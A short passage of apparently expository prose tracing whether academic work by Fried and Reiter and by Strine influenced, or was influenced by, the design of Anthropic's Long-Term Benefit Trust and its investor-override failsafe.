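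The paper can't have inspired the failsafe, which Anthropic adopted three years earlier. Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's meltdown might explain it, since the Trust's terms date from June 2023, between that crisis and OpenAI's. The dates fit, and lawyers designing such a trust could easily have known about the most famous recent failure of a similar board. But Fried and Reiter cite no statement from the designers confirming this, even though two of the designers read the paper. Anthropic explained the failsafe by calling the Trust an experiment that might need correcting.

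Fried and Reiter expect any future company with guardians to let investors remove them, as Anthropic did in 2023. Within six months of the paper, however, Anthropic itself seems to have done the opposite, contrary to the paper's advice. Strine's influence is harder to trace because he wrote mainly for legislators. He does thank David Berger, another of the Trust's designers, for prompting him to take up the subject, so in that case one of Anthropic's lawyers influenced the scholar.
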